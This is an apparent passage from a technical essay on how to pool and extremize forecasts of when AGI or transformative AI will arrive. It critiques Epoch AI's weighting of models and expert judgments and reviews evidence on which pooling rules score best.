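Biological anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime. It then estimates when someone could afford that much. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next ones are to succeed. The phase transitions model extrapolates from how often the world economy has shifted to much faster growth. The insights-based model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. The whole brain emulation model forecasts when people will be able to simulate an entire human brain in detail.

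| Judgment | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Published pool | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

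Cotra and Karnofsky, who both worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave their personal forecasts. Epoch AI warns that the ten sources don't all define the milestone the same way.

Applying both rules to the rounded numbers in these tables gives the following results:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, average of probabilities | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, geometric mean of odds | 6% | 24% | 51% |
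| Judgments, average of probabilities | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgments, geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% | 88% |

The choice of pooling rule changes the models' combined forecast for 2050 by five percentage points and barely changes the combined judgments for years before 2100. Most of the 44-year gap between the two medians would therefore have remained if Epoch AI had used the same rule for both groups.

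The published figure for the models in 2050 is 27%, not 29%, because Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each forecast and averaged the curves. As with some ESPAI answers, the curves don't always match the numbers they were fitted to. A rough fit to the biological anchors forecast, counting from 2022, gives 13%, 42% and 80% for the three years, instead of 8%, 47% and 78%. Using those values in the average gives 9%, 26% and 52%, which is close to the published pool. The misfit is easiest to see in 2030, when the published pool is 8% even though four of the five models give less than 8% and the fifth gives 8%.

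### Mixing hypotheses and combining evidence

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities because each model starts from different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, the probability of AGI by a given year is

P(AGI) = P(M₁) × P(AGI | M₁) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(AGI | Mₙ)

where P(Mᵢ) is the probability that model i's assumptions are right. This is a linear pool whose weights are those probabilities.

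Suppose someone thinks two models are equally likely to be right. The first gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and the second gives it 0.1%. That person's probability has to be the average, 30%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.7%, which would make sense only if they thought the first model had about a 6% chance of being right. The second model's low number follows from its own assumptions, so it isn't a reason to doubt the first model.

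A low number from a person may reflect evidence that the others don't have. Epoch AI treated the five judgments as forecasts that already took everything into account, including other people's views, and wanted to combine the information behind them. It chose the geometric mean of odds as forecasting best practice, in line with Sevilla's general advice.

Statisticians have long used mixtures in this way. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1965 proposal by Roberts to combine the distributions of two experts or models, and likens it to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability given the data.

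### Are the models really rivals?

The formula requires that no two models can be right at once, which is doubtful for these five.

Semi-informative priors are designed to leave out most of what people know about AI. They start from how long researchers have tried to build AGI without success and how much effort has gone in. Biological anchors add estimates of how much computation AGI needs. Someone could accept 11% as the probability of AGI by 2050 given only the history of failed attempts, and 47% once the computation estimates are included. That person should forecast 47%, because averaging the two numbers would partly discard the computation estimates.

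Whole brain emulation raises a different problem because it is another route to AGI. If machine learning has a 47% chance of producing AGI by 2050, and emulation independently has a 25% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. A weighted average of the two can't exceed 47%. The routes probably aren't independent, as Epoch AI notes, but a second route can only raise the total. The emulation model hardly affects the published result because its weight is 0.03, but the mistake of averaging separate routes would matter in a pool that gave large weights to several of them.

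The models also share assumptions. Forecasts based on biological anchors and whole brain emulation both depend on computing power continuing to get cheaper. If it stopped getting cheaper, both would predict AGI too early, and pooling them would do little to correct the error.

Some of the models are already mixtures. Cotra's report weights several estimates of the computation required, ranging from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Davidson's approach weights different rules for learning from failure. Mixing these models again does no harm, since a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. But "biological anchors" should be read as a weighted set of hypotheses rather than a single one that is either right or wrong.

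### What if none of the models is right?

Epoch AI's staff rated how likely each of five models was to be "essentially accurate". A rater could reasonably give all five low ratings, but Epoch AI rescaled the resulting weights to sum to one, which removes any probability that all five are wrong.

An analyst can put it back by adding a "none of these" category. If that category has a weight of r and its own forecast is q, the pooled probability becomes

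(1 − r) × (pool of the models) + r × q

Suppose r, the chance that all the models are wrong, is 30%. The models' average of 29% for AGI by 2050 then becomes 23% if q, the chance of AGI by 2050 in that case, is 10%. It becomes 37% if q is 57%, the figure from the pooled judgments. Leaving out the possibility that all the models are wrong is the same as assuming that q is 29%, which means their average would be right even if every model were wrong. Choosing q is hard because none of the models can provide it.

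People who build timelines models often make this kind of correction by hand. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland's two models for the arrival of a superhuman coder (an AI able to take over an AI company's coding) had medians of 2027 and 2028. His final forecast, which also allowed for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, had a median of 2030. No linear pool of the two models could have produced that date, because a linear pool's median always lies between the earliest and latest medians of its sources.

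Lifland made a similar change to a later model of when AI will fully automate an AI company's coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

In the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model gave this milestone a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead considered this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The formula gives almost the same result if a "none of these" category has a weight of 20% and forecasts of 20% and 40% for those dates.

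Averaging models can also make sense even if none of them is right. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) says that combining models reduces the risk of relying on a single misspecified one. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't favor the linear pool over other rules, which also spread the risk. On this rationale, the weights can't be the models' probabilities of being right, because all of the models may be wrong.

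### Judgments can be mixtures too

The case for combining the judgments by their odds assumes that people bring different evidence. They may instead have considered the same models and trusted them to different degrees.

Suppose two forecasters are each weighing a fast model, which gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, against a slow one, which gives it 0.1%. One puts 90% on the fast model and forecasts 27%, while the other puts 10% on it and forecasts 3%. Averaging their probabilities gives 15%, the same as giving each model a 50% chance. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of just under 10%, which corresponds to giving the fast model only a 32% chance, a shift toward the slow model that neither forecaster had evidence to justify.

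This is close to the situation in the review. Epoch AI says that Karnofsky drew on several of the models and that Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own biological anchors model. Cotra's work therefore appears in both tables and is pooled by both rules. This overlap also means the two groups share evidence. The survey is already a linear pool of several hundred people's forecasts, while the Samotsvety figure is the geometric mean of eight people's odds.

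The reason forecasts differ is a better guide to the right pooling rule than whether they come from models or people. When forecasts differ because people trust different theories, averaging the probabilities makes sense even if every source is a person. When several models use different data to estimate the same quantity, there is a case for combining their estimates as evidence.

### What the weights mean

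In a linear pool of rival models, a weight of 0.50 means a 50% chance that the model is right. Under the geometric mean of odds, a weight measures how strongly a source can move the result and isn't a probability. If Samotsvety's odds rose tenfold, its weight of 0.40 would multiply the pooled odds by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

Epoch AI nevertheless asked its staff for probabilities in both cases. For the judgments, staff rated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated. But all five could be well calibrated at once, so these ratings need not sum to one. A staff member who gave every source a 90% chance of being calibrated would produce the same weights, 0.2 each, as one who gave every source 10%. Calibration is also a poor measure of how much evidence a forecaster has. Someone who always gives the historical average can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about AI.

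*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* treats a weight as a measure of one source's quality relative to another. Estimating that weight requires past outcomes, which AGI forecasts lack.

Eight Epoch AI staff members gave weights, and Epoch AI rescaled each person's weights and took the plain average. Under either rule, pooling with these average weights gives the same result as computing a separate pool for each staff member and then combining the eight pools equally by that rule. The published averages for the models differ slightly from the averages of the individual answers. The eight weights for biological anchors average 0.52, but the published figure is 0.50. Those for phase transitions average 0.14, but the published figure is 0.16. The difference adds less than one percentage point to the 2050 result.

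The individual answers differ far more than that. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave them 0.14. With the rounded inputs, the first person's weights give a 41% chance of AGI by 2050 and a median in the 2060s. The second person's weights give 16% by 2050 and only 33% by 2100. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) says that a linear pool's performance depends critically on its weights and calls equal weights the standard benchmark. Here, equal weights would give 20%.

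The judgments are much less sensitive to the choice of weights. Their pooled forecast for 2050 ranges only from 54% to 59% across the staff members' weights, because three of the five sources are within three points of each other.

For 2050, the pooled model forecast depends more on the weights than on the pooling rule. Changing the rule moves the result by five points, while switching from one staff member's weights to another's can move it by 25. Epoch AI concluded that the pooled forecasts are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the rule, which is probably right for very late dates. The published linear pool doesn't reach 90% until 3022, because the models with long timelines still leave a lot of probability unassigned. Taking the geometric mean of odds would probably bring that date forward by centuries, because the fitted biological anchors curve gets very close to 100%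 and its log odds would then dominate the average.

### Pooling in stages

Analysts with many sources often pool forecasts within groups and then pool the groups. This prevents a group from gaining influence just by having more members. If an analyst gives models half the total weight, adding five more variants of biological anchors doesn't increase the models' share.

With a single rule throughout, the stages don't change the answer, provided that each source ends up with the same total weight. With two rules, the order matters. Take the three invented sources from earlier, which give AGI within two years a 24.4%, 8.3% and 0.6% chance. Group the short and middle sources together, and keep a third of the total weight on each source:

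| Short and middle sources | Result with the long source | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | Average of probabilities | 11.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average of probabilities | 9.9% |
| Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | 5.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean of odds | 5.4% |

The final step matters most here because it determines how far the long source, which is the outlier, can pull the result down.

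If several people forecast what would happen under each of two rival theories, it makes sense to combine their forecasts under each theory first and then mix the theories. An expert's evidence about how fast current methods will improve is useful if AGI will come from those methods, but much less useful if AGI will need a breakthrough. If each expert mixes the theories first, it is impossible to tell which theory a high or low forecast was about.

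Epoch AI didn't combine its two groups, whose published results for 2050 were 27% for the models and 57% for the personal judgments. With equal weights, the average would be 42% and the geometric mean of the odds would be 41%. The weights matter more than the rule here too. The average would be 50% if the models got a quarter of the weight and 35% if they got three quarters.

It isn't clear that analysts should pool models and personal judgments at all. Epoch AI describes the models as roughly a way to form a prior, and the judgments as roughly what people believe after considering further evidence. If that is right, the judgments already reflect the models, and averaging the two moves the forecast part of the way back to the prior. An analyst who trusts the judgments should use them alone, and one who doesn't could start from the models and update on specific evidence.

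### When several methods agree

The AI Futures Project used a weighted mixture of three methods for its 2026 forecast of fully automated coding. One extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, another the speedup that AI gives software engineers, and the third the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author chose their own weights. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the speedup method got the most weight partly because it is clearer what speedup would correspond to full automation than what revenue would.

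All three methods use the same underlying model of AI progress and differ mainly in how they estimate the amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that full automation requires. If their errors are independent, combining the three estimates should give a narrower range than any one of them alone. A mixture can't narrow the range this way, because averaging three identical curves gives the same curve.

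Daniel Kokotajlo made up for this by hand. He was struck that the three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", so he made his final forecast slightly more confident than the model's. That is reasonable in principle, but he set the parameters for all three methods using his own guesses. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The agreement therefore supports little more than a small increase in confidence.

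Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about AGI forecasting as a whole. They note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and they consider this more convincing than a shift in one method alone. They don't pool the forecasts, and they caution that all the methods share significant limitations.

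## When should a pooled forecast be made more extreme?

Daniel Kokotajlo made his forecast for fully automated coding slightly more confident than the model's when three methods produced nearly the same date. Extremizing makes that kind of adjustment by rule, moving a pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%.

Making the pooled forecast more extreme is right if two experts each reached 80% on separate evidence, since together their evidence supports 94%, but wrong if they both read the same report. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) points out that the forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how far to extremize.

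### Adding evidence instead of averaging it

In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) describes a model for calculating the right amount of extremizing. In its simplest form, an event has a 50% chance of happening, and each of n forecasters sees a noisy signal about it, a number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The curve is centered on μ if the event will happen and on −μ if it won't.

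A forecaster who sees the number x compares the heights of the two curves at x. The ratio of the heights is exp(2μx/σ²), so the forecaster reports log odds of

ℓ = 2μx/σ²

If the signals' noise is independent, someone who saw all n signals would multiply the n ratios. Multiplying the ratios means adding the log odds, so the combined log odds are ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ. The geometric mean of odds gives only the average of these log odds, so its log odds need to be multiplied by n. The factor is smaller when the forecasters' evidence overlaps, and it is 1 when they all see the same signal.

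If the forecasters started somewhere other than 50%, each report also includes the log odds they started from, b. Adding up the reports would count b n times. The solution is to add up the n updates and count b once, which gives b + (ℓ₁ − b) + … + (ℓₙ − b). With an adjustable factor d in place of n, the general formula is

pooled log odds = b + d × (average log odds − b)

Setting d to 1 gives the ordinary geometric mean of odds, and setting it to n adds up all the evidence. The baseline, b, is the starting point.

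*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the baseline, while many other researchers define it as moving away from 50%. The paper's example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. Suppose two forecasters in Phoenix each say 30%, based on separate evidence. With a baseline of 10% and a factor of 2, the formula gives 62%. If the baseline is 50% instead, it gives 16%, as though both forecasters had found evidence against rain.

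Even separate observations don't always justify a factor of n. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and ten forecasters each see a different flip land heads. Each gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will be heads. Adding up their log odds gives odds of 1,024 to 1, but the right odds are 11 to 1, a factor of about 3.5 rather than 10. The ten flips are all evidence about the same bias, and the next flip would still be partly luck even if everyone knew the bias exactly. Much of the evidence about AGI is similar. People who follow different benchmarks are still learning about one underlying pace of progress, and knowing that pace wouldn't settle the arrival date.

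### A factor for when nobody knows the overlap

An analyst usually can't tell how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that does reasonably well regardless. Their forecasters estimate a number, such as next year's economic growth, and the analyst knows the estimates and the prior expectation, such as the historical average. The analyst averages the estimates and multiplies the distance from the prior by

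d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

This is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.42 for three, 1.62 for ten and 1.72 for 100. It approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows.

The result assumes that the forecasters' evidence is substitutable, meaning roughly that each extra piece is worth less to someone who already has the others. The exact condition, called projective substitutes, concerns any two groups of forecasters, A and B. Group A predicts the estimate that B would make from B's evidence. If both groups then learn one more forecaster's evidence, A's prediction of B's estimate must not get worse on average.

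Evidence can violate this condition. Suppose AGI will arrive soon only if the next generation of chips suits a new training method. One forecaster knows which chips are coming and another knows which chips the method needs. Neither fact is useful alone, so both forecasters say 50%, although together they know the answer. No pooling rule can recover that answer from two reports of 50%.

For three forecasters with substitutable evidence, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that an extremized average achieves at least 60% of the possible reduction in expected squared error, while their guarantee for a plain average is 52%. The possible reduction is the difference between the error from using the prior alone and the error of someone who knows all the forecasters' evidence and how it fits together. Both guarantees hold however the substitutable evidence is distributed among the forecasters. They apply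 on average over the possible outcomes, so they don't rule out a large error on a single question.

Two extreme cases from the same paper show why the factor is a compromise. In one, three forecasters have entirely separate evidence, and in the other they all have the same evidence. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each factor achieves.

| Factor | Separate evidence | Identical evidence |
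|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 56% | 100% |
| 1.42 | 72% | 83% |
| 3 (adding all updates) | 100% | −300% |

The −300% means that the squared error is four times what the analyst would get by ignoring the forecasters and using the prior. Adding up everyone's updates is therefore very risky for an analyst who isn't sure that the forecasters have separate evidence.

The guarantee also gets weaker as the group grows, so it is weakest for the factor of 1.73, which applies to large groups. For 100 forecasters, it is only 2.6% of the possible improvement, compared with 1.9% for the plain average.

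### Does the result apply to probabilities?

The theorem is about estimates of numbers, and applying it directly to probabilities can give impossible values. If the average forecast is 90% and the baseline is 50%, a factor of 1.73 gives 119%. Multiplying log odds avoids this problem, and forecasters have used the same factor there, but the proof doesn't cover log odds, and Neyman leaves open whether a similar guarantee holds for them.

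A looser argument supports using the factor anyway. *Extremizing with the logistic model* (Moss, 2023) assumes that forecasters are equally skilled, but that their log odds reflect on average only a fraction λ of what the available information supports. Dividing the average log odds by λ corrects for this. A factor of 1.73 corresponds to a λ of 0.58, so anyone who uses it assumes that a typical forecaster moves 58% as far from even odds as they should. If forecasters are overconfident, λ is above 1 and the pooled forecast should be made less extreme.

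Satopää and colleagues find that, in their model, moving the pooled forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt in all but trivial cases. They average a quantity closely related to log odds, and they assume that every forecaster is calibrated and that the event's prior probability is 50%.

That last assumption matters a great deal. In *Robust forecast aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) studied how an analyst should pool forecasts of a yes-or-no event without knowing the model behind them. They found that, with many forecasters whose signals are independent given the outcome, no pooling rule does better in the worst case than always forecasting 50%. A missing baseline could cause this problem. Suppose ten forecasters with separate evidence all say 60%. If they started at 50%, they all found evidence for the event, and their combined evidence supports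 a forecast of 98%. If they started at 70%, they all found evidence against it, and their combined evidence supports a forecast of 3%.

### What extremizing does to a timeline

The usual approach for AGI is to multiply the pooled log odds for each year by the same factor, with 50% as the baseline. The result is still a valid cumulative curve because multiplying by a positive number keeps the log odds in the same order. The table shows the results of applying four factors to the geometric mean of odds for the three invented sources. The second is Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for three forecasters, and the third is their limit for large groups.

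| | Factor 1 | Factor 1.42 | Factor 1.73 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Within 5 years | 25.7% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| Within 10 years | 53.6% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 60.6% |
| Within 20 years | 79.7% | 87.3% | 91.4% | 98.4% |
| Within 50 years | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Median | 9.2 years | 9.2 years | 9.2 years | 9.2 years |
| 80% interval | 2.7 to 31 years | 3.8 to 22 years | 4.5 to 19 years | 6.0 to 14 years |

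Making the forecast more extreme doesn't move the median, because the log odds there are zero and stay zero when multiplied by any factor. The probability that AGI has arrived by a given date falls for dates before the median and rises for dates after it, so the distribution narrows around 9.2 years.

With a factor of 1.73, the 80% interval runs from 4.5 to 19 years. The medians of the short source (4 years) and the long source (24 years) are now both outside it. The pooled forecast would therefore make the central estimates of two of the three forecasters unlikely extremes, even though it includes their forecasts.

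Making the pooled forecast more extreme lowers the chance of AGI within two years from 5.4% to 0.7%, even though one of the three sources puts it at 24%. For a government deciding whether to prepare for early arrival, this is a much larger change than most of those from switching between the basic pooling rules.

### Even odds make a poor baseline

A baseline of 50% makes little sense when applied to every year of a timeline, though it may be reasonable for a single yes-or-no question on which nobody has any information. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by next year and a 50% chance of arriving by a century from now must think it will arrive either within the next year or more than a century from now. Nobody starts from that view, but using it as the baseline keeps the pooled median fixed at 9.2 years.

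A better baseline would be a prior arrival curve, meaning the distribution that the forecasters would have given before seeing the evidence that now separates them from it. The formula stays the same, but b changes from year to year. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is lognormal with a median of 40 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 in log years. At year 5 it gives 8.3%, or log odds of −2.40. The unextremized pool gives 25.7%, or −1.06. With a factor of 1.73, the pooled log odds become

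−2.40 + 1.73 × (−1.06 + 2.40) = −0.08

which is a probability of 48%.

| | Prior | Pool without extremizing | Extremized from 50% | Extremized from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 2.3% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| Within 5 years | 8.3% | 25.7% | 13.7% | 48.1% |
| Within 10 years | 17.8% | 53.6% | 56.2% | 79.7% |
| Within 20 years | 32.2% | 79.7% | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Median | 40 years | 9.2 years | 9.2 years | 5.2 years |
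| 80% interval | 5.9 to 273 years | 2.7 to 31 years | 4.5 to 19 years | 2.0 to 15 years |

With the same sources and the same factor, the chance of AGI within five years is 48% if the prior is the baseline and 14% under the other baseline. Using the prior as the baseline means counting the sources' forecasts as evidence for earlier arrival, which moves the median from 9.2 to 5.2 years. If the prior put AGI earlier than the pool does, the median would move later.

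Some prior curves also make the formula give impossible results. With a factor of 1.73, if the prior's log odds ever rise more than 2.4 times as fast as the pool's, the extremized probability that AGI has arrived by a given year falls during those years, which a cumulative probability cannot do. This can happen when the prior is very confident.

The larger problem is finding the prior, which can change the result substantially. In Epoch AI's old review, five personal judgments pooled to a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the review described its models as roughly a way to form a prior. Applying Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for five forecasters, 1.53, raises the 57% to 61% if the prior is 50%, to 72% if it is the models' pooled 27%, and to 82% if it is the 11% from the semi-informative priors model alone.

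### Raising a density to a power

Another way to extremize a timeline is to raise the whole pooled density to a power above one and rescale it to total 100%. This method still relies on a baseline, but leaves it implicit.

The density pool of the three invented sources is lognormal, with a median of 9.2 years and a standard deviation of 1 in log years. Raising its density over log years to the power 1.73 leaves the median unchanged and cuts the standard deviation to 0.76, but raising its density over ordinary years to the same power lowers the median to 6.0 years.

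The answers differ because a density is a probability per unit of time, so it changes when the unit does. Converting a density from log years to years means dividing it by t. In an ordinary density pool the weights sum to one, so the pooled density is correctly divided by t once. After the analyst raises the pool to the power 1.73, the weights sum to 1.73 and the divisor becomes t^1.73, which favors early dates because of the extra factor of t^0.73.

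Including a prior density f₀ fixes this. The extremized density is then

c × f(t)^d × f₀(t)^(1−d)

where f is the density pool and c rescales the total to one. The exponents d and 1 − d sum to one, so the answer is the same in any unit. Leaving out the prior is equivalent to using a flat one. In ordinary years, a flat prior treats every calendar year as equally likely. In log years, it treats a wait of one to two years as being as likely as a wait of 10 to 20.

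| Density pool | Median | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not extremized | 9.2 years | 27.3% | 78.3% |
| Power 1.73, in log years | 9.2 years | 21.3% | 84.8% |
| Power 1.73, in years | 6.0 years | 40.5% | 94.3% |
| Factor 1.73, with the 40-year prior | 6.5 years | 37.7% | 90.8% |

A factor of 1.73 also narrows the density pool less than it narrows the pool of yearly odds. Multiplying each year's log odds by 1.73 has about the same effect as raising the density pool to a power of 3 in log years. The power of 3 gives 15% by year 5 and 91% by year 20, while the yearly factor gives 14% and 91%. A power of 3 would be appropriate if the three sources had made entirely separate measurements of the arrival date. On this timeline, the yearly factor is therefore roughly equivalent to assuming no overlap between the sources, even though it looks like a cautious compromise.

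The cause is the same as with the biased coin. Even if we knew that AGI would arrive within five years, the sources' signals would still tend to agree, because they all depend on the exact date. Treating each year as a separate yes-or-no question ignores this, so applying a factor from ordinary forecasting questions to every year is likely to make the timeline too narrow.

### When the argument applies to AGI

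Extremizing is most justified when each forecaster has seen evidence the others haven't. Suppose outside forecasters give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years, and one well-calibrated researcher at each of three companies gives it 30% after seeing that company's unreleased systems. The outsiders' 10% is a sensible baseline because it leaves out what the insiders saw. Extremizing the insiders' 30% away from that baseline by a factor of 1.42 gives 43%, while adding up all the evidence gives 86%. With a 50% baseline, the same factor would lower the forecast to 23%, even though all three insiders found evidence for a higher probability than the outsiders gave.

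Even here, the companies use similar methods and their researchers read the same papers, so 86% would be hard to defend. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to increase with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity. They expect it to decrease with collaboration, shared resources and the difficulty of the problem. AGI forecasters are fairly diverse, but they share a lot of material, and the problem is among the hardest in forecasting.

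When forecasters share evidence, their average may already be too extreme. The biased coin can illustrate a case that Lichtendahl and colleagues work through. One person sees two flips, both heads. Another sees one of those flips and a third, which lands tails. They give the next flip a 75% and a 50% chance of heads, which average to 62.5%. Together they have seen two heads and one tail, which supports only 60%. The average is higher because it counts the shared head twice.

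The argument for extremizing fails altogether if the sources disagree because they rely on rival theories. In that case, a forecaster who expects AGI in 4 years and one who expects it in 24 do not each have part of the evidence for 9.2 years. If exactly one of the three invented sources is right and nobody knows which, the 80% interval of the pool extremized from 50% would contain the arrival date only 43% of the time, while the linear pool's interval would contain it 80% of the time.

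Extremizing also fails if the forecasters are overconfident. This is a serious concern because only 26% of the experts in Cooke's studies passed a calibration test. Extremizing has improved accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions, but those questions resolve often enough for an analyst to check calibration and estimate both the factor and the baseline, which isn't possible for AGI arrival.

For a pool of surveys, platforms and public statements, a factor of 1 is therefore the better default. An analyst who wants to use a higher factor should be able to name the private evidence each source has, state the prior curve, and show how much the answer changes under a different prior.

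## Which pooling rules have been most accurate?

Researchers have compared pooling rules on hundreds of questions that have since resolved. On yes-or-no questions, averaging log odds has usually been slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities, and extremizing has often improved accuracy further. Far fewer questions about AI progress have resolved, and on several of those, the rules that usually do better would have been less accurate than the alternatives.

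### Brier scores and log scores

Most of these tests use either the Brier score, which is the forecast's squared error, or the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.0, while a forecast of 0.5% gets 0.99 and 5.3. The Brier score can't go above 1, but the log score has no upper limit.

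Brier scores are best compared within a study, because some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, and some sets of questions are harder than others.

### Geopolitical tournaments

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The geometric mean of odds beat both the average probability and the median on the Brier score, which persuaded Sevilla to recommend it. An extremized version did better still, with the best extremizing factor somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. A pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% with the lowest factor and 97% with the highest.

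A companion paper by several of the same researchers, *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), tested extremizing on means and medians. It used 80 two-option questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, from a tournament with 1,973 forecasters. For each question, the researchers split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise, then looked for the extremizing factor that gave each pool its best Brier score.

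| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Brier score before extremizing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert half | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert half | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert half | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert half | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing cut the scores by 9% to 29%. The median scored better than the mean before extremizing and worse afterwards. The mean of the less expert half went from the worst score in the table to the best.

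Baron and colleagues think means need more extremizing than medians because random errors pull means toward 50%. If the evidence supports 99%, a forecaster can err upward by only one point but downward by many. Such errors have little effect on the median. Both means and medians also need some extremizing because people give forecasts closer to 50% when they know they are missing information, and non-experts presumably do this more.

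These gains are probably overstated, since the researchers chose each factor using the same questions they scored it on. They report that in later work the best factor was sometimes below 1, presumably because those forecasts were already too extreme. Extremizing each forecast before averaging the probabilities did worse than extremizing the average, perhaps because it also exaggerates forecasts on the wrong side of 50%.

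Newer work has also found an advantage for the median over the plain mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled the first 30 forecasts on each tournament question, and the median generally had the better Brier score. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, however, averaging probabilities worked about as well as taking the geometric mean of odds. In that experiment, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. All the probabilities they gave were between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar results.

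### Metaculus questions

Sevilla later ran a larger comparison on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table shows each rule with equal weights and with weights that favor more recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favored | Log, recent forecasts favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
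| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of log odds, best constant factor (1.50 or 1.55) | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, baseline 50% | 0.126 | 0.393 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, baseline 36% | 0.120 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities on both scores, even though averaging probabilities is the method with a mathematical guarantee under the Brier score. Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor did about as well as the best constant factor. This is better evidence for extremizing than the tournament results, because Sevilla took the factor from theory instead of fitting it to the questions.

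Changing the baseline from 50% to 36% helped as much as extremizing from 50% had. But 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Sevilla acknowledged that using it was a kind of cheating, though the share seemed fairly stable over time.

The most useful result in the table may be that favoring recent forecasts improved the Brier score of the three simplest rules by 0.013 to 0.016. Switching from the mean of probabilities to the mean of log odds improved it by only 0.006 to 0.008.

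### When the two scores disagree

Another analyst tested an extremizing factor of 2.5 on 847 Metaculus questions. In pools that favored recent forecasts, extremizing improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386, which is also worse than the median's 0.380. Among these methods, the extremized pool ranked first on Brier score and last on log score.

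The large factor caused this by turning moderate doubts into near-certainties. It lowers a pooled forecast of 10% to 0.4%. If the event then happens, the Brier score rises from 0.81 to 0.99 and the log score from 2.3 to 5.5. A few surprises can therefore outweigh many small gains under the log score.

We learn even less from counting correct calls. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of two forecasts of 30% and 80%. Averaging the probabilities gives 55%, the geometric mean of odds gives 57%, and multiplying the odds gives 63%. All three results are above 50%, so they count as "yes" and the rules would tie on this question. Extremizing away from 50% never moves a forecast across 50%, so it can't change the count.

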